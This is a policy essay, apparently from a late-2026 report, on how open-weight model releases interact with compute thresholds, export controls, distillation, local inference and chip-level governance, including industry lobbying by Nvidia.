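There is no public evidence that a company cut short its planned tests in 2026 to keep up with a competitor. Meta took about ten weeks over Muse Spark Open even though Kimi K3 was already available. Moonshot moved faster. It released K3's weights eleven days after launch, which gave outside researchers very little time to examine the model through the paid service first.

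Competition can also weaken a safety decision without shortening the tests. Developers often ask how much danger a release would add to what is already available. OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with existing open models and concluded that it would increase biological capabilities slightly at most. The comparison is reasonable, since keeping a model private achieves little if attackers can download an equally good one. But each release makes the next one easier to justify. Ten models that each add a little risk could together add a great deal, even if every developer tested carefully and correctly found that its own contribution was small.

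Just Security's article proposes testing all models, open and closed, for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the results. If regulators set absolute limits on these risks, a developer could not pass by pointing to an equally dangerous model that someone else had already released.

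## The case that open release weakens compute controls

Safety tests can find a dangerous model only after somebody has trained it. Governments can use compute controls earlier, to learn about large training runs or keep the necessary chips from certain developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that regulators like this approach because a large training run uses too much power to hide easily, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and officials can count operations. Critics argue that open release makes a model's abilities available without the equipment that produced them, so governments can control the equipment and still lose control of the abilities.

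### Training-compute thresholds

The European Union and California both use the number of computing operations in a model's training to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it as subject to the same duties (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect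 AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53, a successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model above the threshold. An analysis for the California Legislature quoted the bill's supporters as saying that the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

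The European Commission (2025) tells developers to count the computing used for the main training run and for generating private training data, even data they discarded. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. But Ansari points out that regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

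*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies two conditions for a threshold to work. Advanced models must require large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and any model that can be trained below the line must not be dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, and has in mind an international ban on training above a set line. The European and Californian laws only add duties, so they could work despite some mistakes that would ruin a ban, but the line must still fall in roughly the right place.

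### Export controls and customer checks

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls set performance limits for chips and cover chipmaking equipment. Amodei argued in Anthropic's July statement that without American chips, China can't build stronger models than the United States because it makes too few chips itself.

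For compute controls to work, officials need to know who is using a chip after its sale and notice when a shipment ends up in another country. They also have to stop restricted companies from renting similar computing power or combining many weaker chips. A US rule of November 2026 addresses some of the renting. Smuggling remains a problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up.

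Customer checks by cloud companies are roughly like those banks make before opening an account. The provider confirms who the customer is, who owns the business and what it wants the machines for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also required reports about clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had very fast internal connections. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold indicates roughly which customers officials had in mind. At 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about four weeks to perform 10^26 operations, and a provider would almost certainly notice a customer renting one for that long.

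Someone running or adapting a finished model needs far fewer machines than someone training one, and looks like any other business customer. A provider sees only what happens on its own machines, even with large jobs, so the checks work best when providers share information.

### One company pays for training

These controls are practical because training is expensive, and if only a few companies can afford it, regulators have only those few to watch. After an open release, everybody else can have the model without paying for the training, which is the purpose of the release for a company that funds free models to sell more chips or cloud computing. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

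A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train an open model must still assess its risks, just as it would for a closed one. But regulators can do much less once the model is released. The Commission can require the developer to recall it from the market, which does not remove the copies that other people already have. According to Barnett, nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, even if the developer never released it.

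Open release also gives people the product of chips they are not allowed to buy. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use, against the terms of its licence. Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. That argument was reasonable, and it is stronger now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. American weights probably add little to the Chinese models the army can already download. They would add much more if an American company released the weights of a model well ahead of anything made in China.

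### Adapting a finished model

Suppose a business retrains Muse Spark Open on 100 million tokens of its own documents. Training takes six operations per active weight per token, by the usual approximation. The model uses 42 billion weights per token, so the job takes about 2.5 × 10^19 operations.

In Europe, somebody who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Muse Spark Open took 10^25 operations to train, the business could do about 130,000 times as much retraining before reaching that limit. California's law excludes the business too, because it applies only to companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, the required compute. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered adapted models only if adapting them took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly.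 That is more than a million times the compute in the example.

The Commission set a high limit so that ordinary businesses could adapt models without excessive paperwork, which seems sensible for most of them. But Gomes argues that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove a model's safeguards, also take very little computing. A regulator cannot tell from the number of operations whether a company has trained a model to apply in-house accounting rules or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

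Gomes adds that researchers have also weakened the safeguards of closed models through services that let customers retrain them. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the customer's data, test the retrained model and close the account.

Further training can also add abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures for three Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025. After pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the models predicted text almost equally well, but their final scores on Anthropic's index of general ability were 130, 133 and 140. Most of the improvement therefore came later, largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Someone who downloads an open model could try to improve it in the same way. But reinforcement learning can take a lot of computing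 power, so the Claude figures don't show that a company with few chips could manage an equally large improvement.

### Distillation and the dispute with China

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens for Fable's output in July 2026, so 10 billion tokens of answers would have cost $500,000. The developer still needs a decent model to train on the answers, but $500,000 is very little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

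Training data generated by a stronger model adds very little to the developer's compute count. If the stronger model uses 100 billion weights for each token, generating 10 billion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.002% of a 10^26 training run. The European Commission's guidelines count those operations when the data is private, but do not expressly require the developer to add the compute used to train the stronger model.

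Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies partly evade the export controls, because it gives them much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Amodei thinks it can bring them within a few months of the best American developers, but not level with them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to The Next Web, three US security agencies in September accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

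Much of the dispute is about how far distillation explains Chinese progress. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have also published training methods that developers elsewhere have adopted. But nobody can rerun Kimi K3's training without the disputed data to see how much worse the model would be. American developers also have a commercial reason to emphasise the role of distillation, which Chinese developers have reason to play down.

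Distillation would weaken export controls even if every model were closed, because anyone who can buy a model's answers can try to train another model on them. Open release makes distillation harder to stop. Anthropic can close accounts or limit how much of Claude's reasoning users see, but nobody can cut off a developer that runs a stronger open model on its own machines. If the developer then releases the distilled model openly, anyone who uses it also benefits from the answers the developer collected.

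### Copies that nobody monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic can watch for misuse because their models run on machines they own or rent. Most AI computing power is elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. Google, Meta and other large companies own much of the rest, so governments could still monitor many of those machines, but only by extending the rules well beyond the companies that train the strongest closed models.

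A popular open model quickly gains many hosts, and a government that wanted Kimi K3 off the market would have to deal with each one. Private copies are even harder to find. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Gomes notes that free programs already run compressed versions of smaller models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see them.

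Gomes instead concludes from this that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users may turn to smuggled chips, foreign services or unofficial copies, and officials will see even less. The evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. The survey is good evidence that people ignore bans at work, but weaker evidence about open weights because it asked about public AI tools, many of which are closed services.

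### How far behind open models are

Raschka's December comparison put the best open model only about three months behind closed ones, which would leave regulators little time to learn what a closed model can do before everybody had something similar. Epoch AI had estimated a similar average gap in October 2025. Its estimate a year earlier was about one year, but it used a different method then, so the gap may have shrunk less than the estimates did.

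The recent estimates use indexes that combine many tests. *Over eight months of progress in two* explains that a single test stops being useful once most models score close to the maximum, while a combined index can keep tracking progress.

Measuring the gap between open and closed models in days can be misleading because progress is uneven. According to the same article, Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. An open model three months behind a jump like that could be far weaker than its closed rival, while in a slow period the two might be hard to tell apart.

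A general index also does not show how far behind open models are in the abilities that matter most for safety. In Meta's tests of the original Muse Spark, an open model scored higher than Muse Spark on obstacles to a biological attack and lower on obstacles to a chemical one. A government that wants to use the gap as a warning period would need to measure it separately for each danger.

### From 10^26 to below 10^25

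Apart from open release, thresholds also weaken because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. A fixed threshold therefore gradually lets through stronger models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates that the computing needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year.

Suppose training a model took 10^26 operations in December 2026, and the number needed to match its ability fell sixfold each year. An equally able model would take 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, still above the European threshold of 10^25, and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, well below it. The requirement would fall to the threshold after log 10 ÷ log 6, or about 1.3 years, in March 2028.

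Other estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to sixtyfold, according to Barnett. The table repeats the calculation for those rates. It also shows how long it would take for the same ability to need less than 10^23 operations, the level the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 operations | Time from 10^26 to 10^23 operations |
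|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The last column is the least certain because it assumes that the gains will continue for years and apply equally to small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement depended on scale, and that small models had benefited much less than earlier estimates implied.

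Open releases probably speed up these gains. Closed developers can keep a better training method to themselves, at least for a while, whereas Nvidia publishes data and code so that other companies can train their own models. But thresholds would need regular adjustment even if nobody released anything, because most developers eventually discover similar methods.

### Claude models below California's line

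Some frontier models already take less computation to train than California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In March 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26 and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. Later models were much more capable, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 also took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credited rapid progress in training methods.

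SB 53's requirement to publish a risk assessment with each new model probably doesn't apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, though Anthropic publishes such assessments anyway. Many of these models may still exceed the European threshold, which is 10^25 operations compared with SB 53's 10^26.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. If leading models need less computing than people thought, a secret project needs less too. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" allows for the strongest models having used more, and that what matters is how much computing dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that an equally strong model would need about 10^26 with the methods of late 2026. If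 Nesov is right, the strongest models are still above both thresholds, but with sixfold efficiency gains each year, an equally strong model would fall below the European one within about 15 months.

Regulators can change the thresholds, but experts disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26, because the computing power used for leading models has doubled about every six months and a low threshold will cover more and more ordinary models. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this change would exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold instead, but that would cover many small developers whose models pose little danger.

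The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but the threshold in the text was still 10^25 in July 2026. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend any changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislators also acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

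### Less time to prepare

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) gave a more reassuring account of efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They described an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of ability as it becomes cheaper, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets more from the computing power it already has. The companies with the most computing power can therefore stay ahead even as older abilities spread. They will usually be the first to discover a dangerous ability, and governments can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences.

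How much time that gives them depends on the difference in computing power. If one developer has 100 times as much as another and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the smaller developer needs about 2.6 years to reach the larger one's present level through efficiency alone, and the larger one will have advanced by then. If the difference is only tenfold, the smaller developer needs about 1.3 years.

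With open release, the smaller developer can use a similar model as soon as any company publishes one, instead of waiting for training to become cheap enough. So can people who could never train a model. Based on the gap Raschka measured in December, the wait is about three months. The leader can still be ahead, as Pilz, Heim and Brown expected, but governments lose most of the time they were supposed to have to prepare.

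Three months might be enough to fix the most serious flaws a new model finds in widely used software, if the developer warns the right people early. It would not be enough for biology if Amodei is right that defences against a new pathogen take years to put in place. In that case, governments could use a threshold to identify the first dangerous model correctly and still have too little warning of the open one that follows.

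## The case that compute controls still hold

An open release gives away a model's weights but not the hardware to run them. Defenders of compute controls therefore argue that governments can still limit harmful uses of open models by supervising large computers. Governments can also limit how often better models appear, because developers need scarce chips to train them.

### The memory a large model needs

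To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in fast memory near the processor. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is the number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion 16-bit weights, so it needs 1,632 gigabytes. Users can compress the weights to eight or four bits, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory. In November 2026 it rented for $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The table shows the smallest number of B300s that could hold each model's weights, using the reported size of 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3.

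| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | B300 chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 16 | 1,632 GB | 6 | $43 | $378,000 |
| Muse Spark Open | 8 | 816 GB | 3 | $22 | $189,000 |
| Muse Spark Open | 4 | 408 GB | 2 | $14 | $126,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 5,600 GB | 20 | $144 | $1,260,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 2,800 GB | 10 | $72 | $630,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 5 | $36 | $315,000 |

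The actual memory requirements are higher, because the chips must also hold the text they are processing. B300s usually come in servers of eight, so a company running Kimi K3 at four bits would probably rent a whole server for about $58 an hour. Analysts cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) thought most companies would struggle to run such a large model on their own machines.

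A criminal group could easily afford $58 an hour, but renting leaves a record. Cloud companies already log each customer's chips, hours and power use for billing and fraud detection, as Ansari points out, so regulators could start with existing data. Software using similar signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested it on customers who were trying to avoid detection. Harmful inference is harder to recognise because the machines do the same work for harmful and harmless requests.

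### Muse Spark Open on a desk

People can avoid cloud records by running a model at home. Meta had Muse Spark Open fix bugs and add features to an iPhone app while running on only two linked Mac Studios, Apple's most powerful desktop computers. According to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), the model takes up about 493 gigabytes in NVFP4, the four-bit format. This is more than the 408 in the table because the format also stores scaling factors, and parts of the model probably keep more bits. A single Mac with 512 gigabytes would have too little working memory left, so Apple puts half of the model's layers on each of two machines. The first machine does its share of the calculation and passes the result to the second.

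On four Macs, the model generated more than 36 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts per machine with smaller models, so four would use around 1,200 watts, less than many electric kettles. Officials can look for secret data centres by their electricity use or heat, but neither would reveal four desktop computers.

Each Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory costs $22,299 (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*), so two cost about $44,600 and four about $89,200. Two Macs with 256 gigabytes cost less than one with 512 (Pandey, 2026, *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*), so four of the smaller ones would provide the same terabyte of memory as two of the larger ones for under $44,600. If Kimi K3 took up proportionally as much extra space in a four-bit format as Muse Spark Open, it would need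 about 1,690 gigabytes, or four of the larger Macs.

Few people would buy the four Macs to save money. At 36 tokens a second, they would generate about 3.1 million tokens a day, and a host would charge $13 for that many at the launch price. The machines would therefore take more than 18 years to pay for themselves, although handling several requests at once would shorten this. The main reason to buy them is privacy, which appeals to hospitals and law firms but also to people with something to hide.

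Hardware prices don't always fall. The memory upgrade cost about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as a similar one in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. But developers are finding ways to fit more ability into less memory. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says matches models with two to three trillion. At four bits per weight, it would need roughly 450 gigabytes and might just fit on a single Mac. If Z.ai is right, the hardware needed to run a model of roughly Kimi K3's standard fell from four desktop computers to one in about four months.

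### Misuse on a large scale

A desktop computer can run a strong model, but only slowly. The slow speed matters more as developers get better results by using more computing power at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways to do this, such as letting a model reason for longer, having it try a problem repeatedly, or making it an agent that uses other software and remembers its earlier work.

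Repeated attempts can turn a weak model into a useful one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a working attack on a computer system each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give it a 99.4% chance of at least one success, but they take 100 times as much computing as a single attempt. The method works only if the user can recognise a success, which is often easy in hacking because the attack either works or fails.

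Ansari suggests that an ability that normally requires 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model did enough extra work at inference. This weakens training thresholds, because the model would fall far below both the European and the Californian ones. But it also strengthens the case for supervising data centres, because each use of the model would require more computing.

The next table estimates the cost of running many agents on Muse Spark Open for 24 hours, with each agent writing 36 tokens a second. It uses the hosts' launch price of $4.25 per million tokens written. The last column shows how many B300s the same money would rent.

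| Agents | Tokens written in a day | Price at a host | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 million | $13 | Less than 0.1 |
| 100 | 311 million | $1,300 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 billion | $13,000 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 31 billion | $132,000 | 770 |

The chip estimates are rough, because agents need extra computing to read, while some of what hosts charge covers other costs and profit rather than chips. Even so, 100 agents might run on one server, while 10,000 would need a small data centre or a lot of rented capacity in a large one. Somebody who wanted to defraud millions of people individually, or attack thousands of companies at once, would find it hard to do so with computers kept at home.

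However, existing compute rules would not cover such a customer. A cluster would need roughly 40,000 B300s to reach the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order, and the operation with 10,000 agents would use about 2% that many. None of the European, American and British thresholds that Ansari compared accounts for inference.

### Controls at inference

Ansari assessed twenty possible controls on inference. Some monitor how customers use a model, others verify what a provider reports, such as which model it is running, and the rest restrict or stop use. One proposed control is to look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.

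That is encouraging, but it does not mean fifteen controls are ready for regulators to use. A provider may have built its monitoring to bill customers or block spam, and that monitoring may be untested against a determined opponent. Ansari found the controls most useful when the provider cooperates and the user has limited skill, and found none adequate against a government running a model on its own machines. Retraining can remove protections built into an open model, though a host can still filter requests or close an account.

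Customer checks are harder for inference than for training, because a host receives a constant stream of small requests, many from other software. A customer can spread requests over several accounts and hosts so that no host sees the whole operation. Closer monitoring would help, but unlike reports about training runs, it would let companies or officials read what ordinary people ask.

Controls built into chips could also reach machines outside the cloud. In one design described in Ansari's paper on hardware, each chip has thousands of small circuits that count down an allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops unless the owner has a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Gomes favours combining open weights with such controls, so that people in poorer countries could download and adapt models while new chips limited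 large, unverified jobs.

No working prototype existed when Ansari reviewed the field. Ansari quoted an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began now, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would keep running without the controls, and so would the Macs people have already bought, unless Apple could and did add limits later. A meter measures only how much computing somebody does, so it could stop someone from running 10,000 agents but not from having one short, dangerous conversation.

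### When a few answers are enough

Some of the worst harms might need very little inference. Four Macs could write a 10,000-token answer in under five minutes and a million tokens in about eight hours. If a model can explain how to get past the main obstacle in producing a pathogen, the user doesn't need to run thousands of agents. They would still need materials, equipment and enough skill to follow the explanation. Controls on compute don't restrict these, though governments can try to control some of them in other ways.

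Repeated attempts help less in biology than in hacking, because the user may need a laboratory to find out which answer is right. A hacker can test each attempt automatically and may be willing to wait. If each of the 100 attempts in the earlier example took 100,000 tokens, four Macs would finish them in a little over three days. The target might repair the flaw in that time, but many organisations take longer.

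Controls at inference are therefore most useful against harms that grow with the number of agents, such as mass fraud, and least useful where one success is enough. Inference is also getting cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance had been falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. After even a ninefold fall, 10,000 agents would cost about as much as 1,100 do now. A regulator that limited inference spending would have to keep lowering the limit, and would catch more ordinary businesses each time.

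### Moonshot's search for chips

Open models fall behind unless somebody trains new ones, and the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that use American chips. The Business Times reported that Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects to take a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power overseas. A US rule that took effect on 19 November threatens that access.

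Moonshot has gone to a lot of trouble to find chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company plans to make its next major model much larger than K3 and wants more chips from Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B300. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* that Moonshot also asked about data centres in Europe, mainly for inference but also for training.

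After the US government announced the new rule, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the November price, that money would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year. At 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, those chips could perform around 7 × 10^25 operations in that time, or seven times the European threshold. Losing that much capacity would matter to Moonshot, which had to turn away subscribers in July because it lacked machines, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

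Some restricted chips probably reach Moonshot anyway. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300s inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

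Even if the documents are genuine, a leak of that size would not defeat the controls. Thirty-two servers with eight chips each hold 256 B300s, which could serve customers by running 32 copies of Kimi K3 at four bits. But at the same 40% of full speed, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than a decade to perform 10^26. Supporting a leading developer's training would take far more smuggled or secretly rented chips than serving its users.

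The forecast that Moonshot will slow down deserves some caution because it comes from unnamed people and depends on the company losing all overseas access, which has not happened. Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, but the new rule can explain little of that delay so far because it took effect that same month. One of The Business Times' sources said that better defences against distillation contributed to the delay, and that the chip rule could now push the release into early 2027 or later.

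Slowing Moonshot down would also not affect the models people already have. American hosts can keep running Kimi K3 on their own Nvidia chips, and American companies can keep releasing new models. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American open model trailed the closed models by 84 days more than the best Chinese open model did. If every Chinese model had disappeared that day, governments would have gained about 12 weeks. The gain would be larger if American companies lost interest in releasing models without Chinese competition, and smaller if they tried to win Moonshot's customers.

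Chip shortages also encourage developers to get more from each chip, as Z.ai appears to have done with GLM-5.4. The controls still matter, since a developer with better methods would be further ahead if it also had more chips. But a method that Z.ai discovers because it is short of chips can spread to companies that have plenty.

### A few companies to deal with

The economics of complements may also help governments. If companies such as Nvidia and Amazon pay for free models in order to sell computing, only a few organisations can afford to produce the strongest ones, and officials know who they are. Officials can ask a large company to test a model or delay its release, and the company has reasons to cooperate. Nvidia needs export licences, for example, and Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services to governments.

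These companies also want customers to run free models on the products the companies sell. If they succeed, most large-scale use will be on a few kinds of chips and in a few companies' data centres, where governments can impose conditions. Gomes cites estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in 2025 and China about 15%. Only 30 countries had public cloud centres with suitable chips. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could therefore cover most large clusters, although American and Chinese companies also rent machines elsewhere.

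But most of this influence ends at release, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Governments therefore have to use it before they know how people will misuse a model, which requires good tests and officials who can act quickly on the results. American officials also have little direct influence over Moonshot, which developed the strongest open model, except through its need for chips.

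Users can change suppliers as well. Muse Spark Open had versions tuned for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple hardware at release. According to PyTorch, Meta wrote some of the model's calculations, such as the step that converts numbers to fewer bits, in Helion, a programming language that works across different makers' chips. On Nvidia's GB300, these ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as versions written in chip-specific languages, including Nvidia's own. The same code worked on AMD's MI350, where it sped up those calculations by similar amounts and the whole model by 3%.

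Meta has good reason to pay for this work because it buys chips on an enormous scale and benefits if AMD's can replace Nvidia's, which would make the two compete on price. If Nvidia gets the free models it wants and Meta also gets cheap chips, no single company will control much of what happens to an open model.

A switch from Nvidia to AMD, Intel or Apple would be inconvenient for the US government but not disastrous, because all four are American companies. The government would have to apply the same rules to all of them, and to products such as an expensive desktop computer Apple sells to the public. A switch to Huawei would be much more serious. Huawei makes chips in China and would have no reason to build in an American control, though it might have to build in a Chinese one.

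Ansari thinks advanced chip production will remain concentrated for only about as long as it would take to develop controls inside the chips and put enough of them into use. If Huawei or another Chinese company can supply good chips in large numbers before then, the United States could still supervise its own data centres, but foreign customers who disliked its conditions could run the same free models on other hardware.

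## Which firms support and which oppose controls on chips

The economics of complements also predicts which companies should support controls on chips. A chip maker wants free models and no limits on who may buy its chips. A cloud company wants chips to be cheap and plentiful, so it gains if a rule stops other buyers from competing for them. A developer of closed models gains when its competitors cannot get enough chips. An application company buys few chips directly and mainly wants several suppliers of models, so it has less reason to lobby for or against controls.

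The interests of chip makers and cloud companies conflict most when chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips. At $30,000 each, buyers outside China would buy all 100, and two fewer for every $1,000 increase in price. Chinese buyers would buy 25 at $30,000, and one fewer for every $2,000 increase.

| | Sales to China banned | Sales to China allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip | $30,000 | $40,000 |
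| Chips for Chinese buyers | 0 | 20 |
| Chips for everyone else | 100 | 80 |
| Nvidia's revenue | $3 million | $4 million |

Without the ban, Nvidia earns a third more from the same number of chips, while buyers outside China pay a third more per chip and get a fifth fewer. These numbers are invented. If Nvidia could make 125 chips, the price would stay at $30,000 even without the ban.

### Nvidia's case against export limits

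Nvidia's lobbying has mostly matched the prediction. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* (2026) reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China. Even if Nvidia had paid for all of it, the cost would have been tiny compared with its sales in China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). At a gross margin of 75%, $14 million of those sales, or about half a day's worth, would cover the lobbying.

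Nvidia's best-known public argument is that export limits strengthen Chinese chip makers. Jensen Huang said in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. A Chinese AI developer that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to get Huawei's working instead, and the software it writes makes those chips more useful to other developers. If Huawei later sells good chips abroad, the US government will have less influence over the world's computing power.

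The work that DeepSeek and Zhipu have done on Huawei's hardware supports this argument. But the Chinese government already planned to replace foreign chips in Made in China 2025, seven years before the American controls of October 2022, so some of this work would probably have happened anyway. The United States and its allies also restrict the chipmaking equipment Huawei depends on, and demand for its chips does not help Huawei much if it cannot make enough of them. Nvidia's claim is therefore strongest if the equipment controls fail, and it has a commercial reason to want those controls to be strict even while it opposes limits on its own sales.

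Huang made a milder case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. By then, Nvidia had reinstated him as chief executive, less than a month after he resigned. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that open models help researchers examine and improve AI. He also said that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He left out his earlier claim about Chinese chip makers and promised full compliance with whatever policy the government sets.

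### Tracking chips after the sale

Nvidia's position on tracking has changed more clearly. In 2025 members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. That August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post against "kill switches" and back doors in chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that they would damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had just questioned Nvidia about such features, so the company also needed to reassure customers.

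Reber's objection is much stronger against remote shutdown than against tracking, since software can report a chip's location without letting anybody turn the chip off. Nvidia now has such software, called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports the measures Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony. Faisal writes that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for government audits.

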